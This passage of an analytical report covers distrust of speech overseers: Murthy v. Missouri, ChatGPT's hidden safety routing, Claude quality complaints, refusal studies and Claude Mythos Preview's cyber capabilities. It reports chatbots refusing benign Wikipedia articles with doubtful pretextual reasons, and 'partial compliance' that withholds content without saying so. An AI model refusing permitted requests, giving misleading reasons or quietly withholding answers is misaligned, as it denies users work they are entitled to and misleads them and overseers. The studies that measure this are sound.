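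Causation was the main obstacle for the plaintiffs. The majority accepted that officials had played a role in some moderation decisions. But platforms had their own reasons to moderate, often used their own judgement, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' posts about Covid before the disputed contacts with officials. The majority thought Hines had the strongest case, but Facebook had started restricting her before almost all of its communications with the White House and the federal health agency. Officials' contacts with platforms had also become much less frequent by the time she sued. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues dissented because they thought she had shown enough to sue.

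The majority did not decide whether any official had unlawfully coerced a platform, or whether the Partnership had acted for the government. Calvert (2024), in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri*, counted this among the ruling's missed opportunities. Each side could therefore keep its view of what had happened. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher who had helped lead the Partnership, said she felt "elated" and "vindicated", according to Scientific American. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, promised to keep seeking evidence of a "vast censorship enterprise", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

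### When the government changed sides

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans through social media companies. The Justice Department, which had defended the case, now agreed with the plaintiffs' account. Bhattacharya had to withdraw as a plaintiff because he became director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants.

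The two sides signed a settlement in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana runs for ten years and forbids CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. It covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they don't threaten the platform. The parties also agreed that nobody should treat the settlement as evidence or an admission about the allegations.

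Supporters presented the settlement differently. Sen. Eric Schmitt had brought the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general, and his office's press release, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), announced that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* quotes the website Reclaim the Net calling the agreement a "formal, court-enforceable admission".

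In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, DiResta (2026) argued that the government had wanted to lose. She has a personal stake, because Hines and Hoft's other lawsuit concerned her former employer, but the text of the decree supports her on the main point. She also noted that the 2020 election and the dispute over a news story about Hunter Biden's laptop happened before Joe Biden became president. The CISA officials the Observatory consulted in 2020 therefore worked for Trump's administration.

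A second settlement, in April 2026, ended a lawsuit by the conservative website The Daily Wire over the State Department's support for companies that rate news outlets. According to DiResta, the settlement bars the department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. No court had ruled on whether the department was responsible for the ratings. The department's Global Engagement Center had already closed after Congress cut off its funding in late 2024, and the department closed the center's successor in April 2025.

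### The Disinformation Governance Board

The Biden administration's Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 without publishing its charter or clearly explaining what it would do. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda department in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They also attacked its director, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, over her past political comments.

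Several days later, the department published a fact sheet describing the board as an internal working group with no operational authority. Its job was to make sure existing work against foreign and criminal disinformation respected free speech and privacy. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, conceded that the department could have explained this better. After three weeks he paused the board and Jankowicz resigned, and in August he abolished it.

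In June, two Republican senators published internal documents that included notes for a planned meeting with Twitter executives. The notes gave critics some reason to think the department wanted closer cooperation with platforms. But the board itself never reported a post or asked anyone to remove one.

The Partnership had explained itself much more fully. It published its rules on scope, held press briefings that drew up to 174 people, and released a long report with figures on every stage of its work. That openness didn't protect it, and Doughty took the figure of 22 million tweets from the report. But the Partnership had no procedure for telling people that analysts had reported their posts, and the public couldn't see the tickets until the House committee released them three years later. ADN America, an outlet hostile to the project, pointed out that a later statement by the Partnership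 omitted the State Department's tickets, which its 2021 report had disclosed.

### From misinformation to "woke AI"

The House Judiciary Committee extended the accusation to AI in a December 2024 staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration to find out whether it had pressed them to build censorship into AI products.

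Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its best-known example was a real failure by Google's Gemini, which produced images in February 2024 that changed the race of historical figures, leading Google to suspend the feature. The order applies to government purchases and lets companies comply partly by disclosing a model's instructions and test results. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all users to satisfy its government customers. Someone who objected to officials influencing platforms under Biden could object to this for the same reason, although setting terms for a purchase differs from threatening a company with punishment.

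The accusation has also reached government AI testing. The US AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, tested new models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The institute had no programme for reporting users' posts. It did test whether people could get around models' safeguards, and people who regard a chatbot's refusals as censorship could see those tests as checks that the censorship works.

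The accusation led to a new name and stated purpose for the centre, but it continued to test models. The two 2026 settlements don't bind the centre, because they cover CISA, the health agencies and the State Department. This is one case, and the change of name also suited an administration that wanted less regulation of AI. It shows that politicians will apply the language of the platform disputes to AI testers, but not that the public distrusts those testers.

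### What did the damage

The evidence best supports political pressure as the cause of the damage to these bodies, because the harm often came before any finding against them. On 13 June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the Observatory. Stamos had left as director, and the university had not renewed DiResta's contract. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the programme but acknowledged funding problems. The Supreme Court's ruling came 13 days after the Platformer report, too late to help the Observatory.

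WFDD, a public radio station, reported that researchers faced large legal bills and that CISA had stopped using its website to correct election falsehoods in real time. Elon Musk sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' group, over a boycott of X, and the group dissolved because of the cost of fighting such claims. DiResta recounts in *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts* that a judge dismissed the case nearly two years later. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled grants for misinformation research and stopped funding the network election officials had used to report false claims.

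Public belief is a less convincing cause. In Pew's June 2020 survey, a month before the Partnership formed, most Americans already suspected platforms of political censorship. That belief made the accusation plausible and gave politicians an audience for it, but Pew had asked about the companies, not the people who monitor them. Meanwhile, support for government steps to restrict false information online, even at some cost to freedom of information, rose from 39% in 2018 to 55% in 2023, according to Pew. Only 39% of Republicans agreed in 2023, compared with 70% of Democrats. Opponents of the overseers were therefore responding to their own voters rather than to a general public backlash.

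Secrecy explains part of the Disinformation Governance Board's collapse, since critics could describe its purpose before the department did. It explains less about the Partnership, which had published its methods and totals before the lawsuits began. People whose posts were reported had the best claim to know more. Notifying them might have made the process seem fairer, as explanations for removed posts did on Reddit, but it would also have shown more people that outsiders had reported their posts.

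The Partnership's accusers could point to things it had actually done, including consulting with CISA, reporting to platforms and defining misinformation broadly. But conduct alone can't explain the damage, because the board had done almost nothing and collapsed fastest. The Partnership's work with platforms and officials made it easier to attack than a university that only published papers would have been.

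External AI evaluators share some of these weaknesses, though this comparison extrapolates from social media. The Partnership had no legal status of its own and relied on good-faith agreements among its members, and outside testers of AI models often depend on access that companies grant voluntarily. Evaluators who also brief governments could face the same accusation of acting for officials. If they published their agreements with companies and governments, including who chose the tests and who could block publication, outsiders would have evidence to check that accusation. Disclosure would not cover an evaluator's legal bills, which a small nonprofit would find harder to absorb than Stanford did.

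## ChatGPT: users' beliefs about hidden rules and secret model changes

Chatbot users have no view counts, so they judge how a company is treating them by the replies they get. In September 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that the tone of replies changed mid-conversation and concluded that OpenAI was secretly switching models. They were right about the switch, but their beliefs about the company's reasons are harder to check.

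### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people liked its warm, chatty manner, though the warmth could turn into flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model agree with users too readily. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) recounts that OpenAI had the old model write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

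Users protested at once. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours, most of them on X. In 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, users expressed an emotional attachment to the model, for instance as a trusted partner. The sample is small, and a search for the model's name mostly finds people who cared about it. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (OpenAI, 2026).

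OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is still hundreds of thousands of people, and it probably understates demand because free users couldn't choose the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that business and education customers, unlike individual subscribers, could keep using it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI announced the retirement openly, and the accusation of secrecy concerned what it had done the previous September.

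### The safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said they follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick.

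On 27 September users reported that one model was answering messages they had sent to another. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, saying that ChatGPT might switch individual messages in conversations on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users who didn't suspect a switch, however, had no reason to ask. The Decoder reported that users had also identified an unlisted model called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

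TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and notes that subscribers couldn't turn off the model switching. Another user ran tests and published the results as *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. TikTok users had investigated suspected shadowbans in a similar way, but ChatGPT users had an advantage because they could sometimes see the name of the model that had answered, whereas creators can never see a ranking score.

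OpenAI had announced the switching 25 days earlier, so it wasn't entirely secret. But many subscribers had probably never read the announcement, and Turley's description covered more conversations than the announcement's example of acute distress had suggested. OpenAI also had a help page on why people might see "Used GPT-5" in ChatGPT. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that the switch was hard to spot in the mobile app.

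The same user claimed to have screenshots proving that OpenAI was switching ordinary messages "for no other reason than to save resources". Screenshots could show that a harmless message had triggered a switch, but not why. An oversensitive filter would also switch harmless messages, much as X's filter wrongly linked Danny Mekić's post to child abuse material. The theory is less plausible for messages switched to a reasoning model, since those usually cost more to run than ordinary chat models. But without figures from OpenAI on how often the filter misfired and what each switch cost, outsiders can't rule it out. Users also suspect a commercial motive behind companies' warnings about dangerous models.

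OpenAI had serious reasons to intervene. TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* links the router to incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusions and to a wrongful-death lawsuit. Someone in a crisis is poorly placed to choose the safest model, and the people most attached to GPT-4o would probably be the first to turn the router off. An off switch could therefore fail the people OpenAI built the router to protect.

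This argument justifies overriding a user's choice, but it doesn't justify making the override hard to see. A few people might reword a dangerous request to get past the router, as spammers adapt to shadowbans, but most distressed users aren't trying to trick anyone. A better reason for discretion is that a notice such as "you seem distressed" could upset people. A label that only names the model would avoid most of that harm.

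### Whether newer models had lost their empathy

Many protesters thought the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Each script was run five times through three OpenAI models, and a system built on a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

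| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115), but the differences in crisis recognition and avoiding harmful advice were not. In a script where a child discloses self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. That supports moving such conversations to a newer model. But the newer models were more likely to give advice that the scoring system rated unsafe. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding harmful advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

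These results don't prove the protesters wrong. Many had months of shared history with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, whereas the researchers sent scripts to the models through OpenAI's programming interface. They also tested only a small GPT-5 model, and their automated scorer may miss what people value in a reply. The 70 conversations per model are repeat runs of 14 scripts, a milder version of the problem with the hourly TikTok readings.

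### What the #keep4o posts asked for

Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts by theme, by users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o and by users' demands. The model labeled 57,419 posts clear enough to classify. The most common theme was OpenAI's response to users and whether they could trust it (15.3%), followed by personal experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). For 7.9% of posts, the main theme was OpenAI's interference with the model, including routing and safety mechanisms.

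Nearly half of the classifiable posts made an explicit demand, and some made two or three. These were the most common:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 46.3% | Explaining major changes, answering users' concerns, acknowledging harm |
| Access | 42.1% | Keeping GPT-4o or bringing it back |
| An end to interference with the model | 20.9% | Routing, hidden substitution, excessive safety measures, needless warnings |
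| User control | 19.8% | Choosing a model and being able to refuse a switch |
| An end to stigma | 12.9% | Objections to portrayals of users as addicted, delusional or fake |

Users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in more posts than they asked for GPT-4o back. In posts objecting to interference, users often argued that the replacements were inadequate (39% of posts) or praised GPT-4o's style (30%), so many were complaining about worse conversations as well as secrecy.

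Wu did not count how many people thought OpenAI had a hidden motive, so the 15.3% figure can't be used to estimate how many believed OpenAI was suppressing discussion. The theme about trust includes accusations of manipulation and of suppressing discussion, but also milder complaints that the company had ignored its users. The instructions for sorting the posts also ruled out guessing at motives that a post didn't state.

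Some OpenAI staff gave users reason to doubt the company's goodwill. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour strayed too far from what its makers intended, and added, "I hope it dies soon". One employee's remark isn't company policy, but it appeared while subscribers were still paying to use the model, and Tyler found that people judge a procedure partly by whether the decision-maker seems respectful and sincere.

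Anyone who uses the hashtag #keep4o has already taken a side, so the posts can't show what ChatGPT users in general believed. Wu also counted posts rather than people, and the average account wrote nearly ten. So far, Wu has checked the sorting only for the reasons users gave, not for the themes or demands, using a sample of 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between a human coder and the majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

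### Complaints that Claude had got worse

Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, made a similar accusation in August and September 2025. Many complained that its answers had got worse, and some concluded that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to save computing power. In a technical account published in September, the company blamed three overlapping infrastructure faults and said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

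One fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests for that model in early August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how requests were distributed among servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, which could easily make the first group feel singled out.

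The people who complained were partly right, because Claude had got worse for many of them, and they noticed a decline that Anthropic's own tests had missed. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's servers, so they depend on its word for the cause. Its denial that it had weakened the model on purpose should change few minds, like the platform's denial in the example of Ana and Ben. The rest of its account deserves more weight, because Anthropic gave dates and symptoms that users could compare with their own records, and admitted embarrassing failures.

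Anthropic's reputation on Reddit improved over the two years to late 2025, despite the dispute. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from forums about AI and used a language model to classify opinions of each company's models. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of posts about Anthropic that were positive rose from about 20% to 35%, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. The negative share for OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, with much of the increase coming before the GPT-4o dispute. These trends reflect everything the companies did, including releasing better products, so they can't show whether Anthropic's explanation restored anyone's trust.

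### What chatbots decline to discuss

Users who suspect a chatbot of following hidden political rules usually have only a few refusals as evidence, whereas researchers can ask the same questions thousands of times. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 156,486 answers by 14 models to requests for information about political figures. Only 3.3% were refusals. The study also looked for "soft censorship", in which a model leaves out an achievement or accusation that most other models mention. Some models were much more restrictive about figures from their makers' part of the world. Noels and colleagues stress that they often can't tell whether a company intended an omission.

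Chatbots may also answer with a warning. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books, 200 of which people had tried to have removed from American schools or libraries. The models refused in only 30 of 40,800 cases, but their answers contained warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often for the challenged books. The gap was widest, at 19 points, for questions about why someone had challenged the book. Accurate answers to those questions would often contain words such as "explicit", which the researchers' software counted as a warning.

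Repeating the same questions over time can reveal changes to a model that a company hasn't announced. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 31% of the articles on subjects that China censors heavily, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

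In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing requests involving two articles, "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", which raised its refusal rate on abortion from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced no change. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion pills that week, but Dai and colleagues call any link speculation.

GPT-4.1 also began refusing more articles on abortion. Follow-up tests sent each request 100 times. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had previously repeated, 75 times out of 100. A user who tried that article once could have concluded either that OpenAI had banned the subject or that OpenAI did not restrict it.

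The reasons in the refusals were often doubtful:

| Reason given | Example | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Length | GPT-4.1 on "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" | GPT-4.1 repeated longer articles in more than 380 other cases |
| Unverified claims | GPT-5 on "Tech bro", which has a section on political ties to Trump | GPT-5 repeated many other pages about public figures and recent events |
| Legal risk | GPT-5 on "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual misconduct | The researchers doubt that repeating Wikipedia creates much legal risk |

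Length accounted for almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. A user who saw the Uyghur example beside the longer articles could reasonably suspect a pretext. But a language model generates its stated reason the same way it generates any other text, and the reason may have little to do with what caused the refusal. A false reason is therefore weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI was hiding the real one. This also complicates the idea that chatbots should explain themselves more. On Reddit, explanations for removed posts were associated with higher fairness ratings, but those explanations came from moderators or bots that moderators had set up.

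### How the wording of a refusal changes people's judgement

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate eight chatbot replies each. Participants played a role, such as a humorist collecting classic jokes for a light-hearted book or somebody looking for jokes to use against a group. The chatbot either answered in full or used one of four kinds of refusal:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
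- a refusal with a reason;
- a redirection, which openly declined but offered related information;
- partial compliance, a deliberately vague answer that didn't mention leaving anything out.

Participants rated all four kinds of reply below a full answer. Flat refusals got the lowest ratings, and partial compliance lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness less than half as much. The kind of reply also affected what people considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the user's motive. High ratings therefore don't show that a content policy is right, because people also tend to like a chatbot that helps with a harmful request.

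People complain that shadowbans are hidden from them, and partial compliance also depends partly on users not noticing that the chatbot has withheld something. Redirection is more open about withholding but scored worse, so openness apparently reduces immediate approval of a company. The survey came immediately after each reply, so it couldn't show how people would feel if they later discovered what the chatbot had held back. In Park and De Freitas's first experiment, trust fell when people learned that a brand had hidden criticism. The participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were also playing roles and reading prepared replies, so they lost nothing when the chatbot refused.

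Most of the nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely used partial compliance, but Dai and colleagues found that newer models increasingly fail to do as asked while never explicitly refusing. AI Watchman leaves such replies out of its refusal rate, so GPT-5's 1.2% may understate how often it withheld something. If companies adopt partial compliance, the kind of refusal users like best, outsiders will find refusals harder to count.

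### Notice, choice and published rules

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Turley cited it when defending the router. OpenAI also lists changes to both the rules and the models in its *Model Release Notes*, so people who noticed a change of manner in the winter of 2025–26 could look it up. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. In January 2026 it made the model GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it announced that it had made the replies more "measured and grounded in tone".

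Such notes reassure people only if they are complete. Naito limited his study to 48 hours because OpenAI kept altering GPT-5 without documenting the changes, and OpenAI had not announced the shift on abortion. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but training only approximates this. A user whose request ChatGPT refuses can't tell whether the model applied a rule, misapplied one or produced a refusal that nobody intended.

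In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and removed much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Judgement may work better than rules in unforeseen cases, but broad values give a suspicious user less to check a reply against.

Users had little of what Tyler calls voice. OpenAI listened in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o, but only after a public protest. A regular procedure could let people contest a model switch after it happens. For example, a novelist whose murder scene triggered the router could report the mistake, and OpenAI could use such reports to correct the filter without letting everyone turn it off.

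None of these chatbot studies tested whether notice, a visible label or a right to object makes people more willing to accept a company's rules. An experiment could show people the same reply from a substituted model with no notice, with the new model's name, or with the name and a reason for the switch, and then ask whether OpenAI had the right to switch. Also asking about government testers and outside evaluators would show whether resentment of a chatbot spreads to the people who check it.

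AI Watchman shows that an independent research group can detect some unannounced changes without a company's permission. But it queries OpenAI's models directly, so it can't observe the router inside ChatGPT. To confirm that OpenAI switches models only for the reasons it gives, an auditor would need the company's routing records, including the messages that set off the filter by mistake.

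## Claude Mythos Preview: a safety warning read as marketing

Some ChatGPT users suspected that OpenAI cited safety to hide efforts to save computing power. Anthropic faced a similar suspicion in April 2026, when it announced its most capable model but declined to sell it to the public, saying it was too good at attacking software. Few people could check that claim at the time, and some thought the warning was an advertisement or an attempt to win favourable laws.

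### What Anthropic said and published

On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company had no plans to make it generally available and instead gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

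Anthropic offered these users up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. So the restricted release still had prospective paying customers, including some of the largest companies in the world.

The announcement described three cases in which maintainers had already fixed the software. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It had found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. It had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026)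 gave the technical details. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash for many flaws that maintainers hadn't fixed yet. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing one letter of the document changes the string completely. Once Anthropic publishes the full description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written that text by 7 April. The hash can't show how serious the flaw is, or how much help the model had in finding it.

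### The GPT-2 precedent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been through something similar as a senior researcher at OpenAI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of a similar size, and no wave of machine-written fakes had followed.

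After Anthropic said the world should have the option of pausing AI development, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (June 2026) brought up GPT-2, calling it "quaint, not dangerous" in hindsight. The blogger conceded that Anthropic might be right this time, but found it convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to want its competitors to pause.

The comparison is fair as far as the people go, but outsiders could test one warning more easily than the other. OpenAI predicted how people would behave, and only time could show whether it was right. Anthropic claimed to have found flaws in named programs, and the maintainers of those programs could confirm or reject the claims within days. The commercial motive was also weaker in 2019, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no product to sell, although the publicity did not hurt it.

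GPT-2 also shows why warnings are hard to prove right. If a company holds back a dangerous model and nothing bad happens, the public sees the same thing as it would after a false alarm. The students' copy makes it more likely that the GPT-2 warning was a false alarm, since anyone could have misused the copy.

### Who reads the warnings as self-interest

Critics make two charges, often together. One is that calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power to customers. The other is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules so that it can comply and smaller rivals can't.

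David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the second charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The following month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the rival company Meta, responded similarly to Anthropic's report of a cyberattack carried out largely by Claude. He thought Anthropic was scaring people so that governments would regulate freely downloadable models out of existence. Sacks repeated the charge about the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

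Ordinary readers and journalists have reached the same conclusion. One Hacker News commenter called the first half of Amodei's June essay on AI policy "regulatory capture propaganda" because it proposed that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should pass technical tests before release. When Anthropic and OpenAI asked on 30 November for limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that they wanted rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors."

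In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the accusation of self-interest and sees Amodei as feeling obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks even when this drew accusations of "hype" and regulatory capture. Neither reply can establish his motives. Rivals' behaviour is slightly better evidence. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to the September essay, which they would be unlikely to do if its main effect were to help Anthropic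 at their expense. But their support also fits the idea that all the leading companies would gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

A third criticism is that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, compares AI companies with cigarette makers in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives, he argues, talk about machines that might one day end civilisation. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He notes that the executives who called for a moratorium on new models in 2023 did not observe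 one themselves.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. They showed randomly chosen people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not significantly reduce concern about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about the immediate problems than about catastrophe.

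The experiments count against the claim that warnings distract the public, at least in the minutes after people read them. But Kayser-Bril's main claim is about politicians. He writes that official documents on AI risk never mentioned societal collapse before 2023, and that the president of the European Commission adopted the industry's language in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Legislators have limited time, so one subject can displace another on their agenda even if voters worry about both. His evidence shows the order of events, but not that the warnings caused the weaker law.

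### What outsiders found in the model

A warning can serve a company's interests and still be accurate. On the day of the restricted release, the programmer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Over the next two months, testers with access to the model produced firmer evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* stressed the less-noticed finding that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

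Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence in June on Anthropic's claim of a leap in two skills, finding flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that turn a known flaw into a working attack. For exploits, Epoch, an independent group, combined about 15 tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, and they had some grounds, because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

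The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing at the time, so some of the increase must have come from people searching harder. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than those earlier tools.

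The researchers concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. They confirmed one of Anthropic's two claims, that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into complete attacks, and left the other open. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic limited the release mainly because of this ability.

### The government intervenes

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for selected users, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. The release came nine weeks after the April warning, whereas GPT-2's full release came almost nine months after its announcement. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, though a cynic could call the sequence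 a well-timed publicity campaign.

Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare argued in October that the government had in effect created a licensing system for AI models, although a presidential order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

People could fit this episode to what they already believed. Someone who had taken Anthropic's warnings seriously might see a government acting on them. Someone who distrusted the Trump administration might see retaliation because, according to the security professionals' association ASIS, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, before a court put the label on hold. The regulatory-capture reading fits less well, since a company seeking favourable rules would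 be unlikely to want an order that took its best products off the market for 19 days. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own statements about danger contributed to the order. If they did, such warnings carry a commercial risk that the advertising theory leaves out.

### What Americans told Verasight

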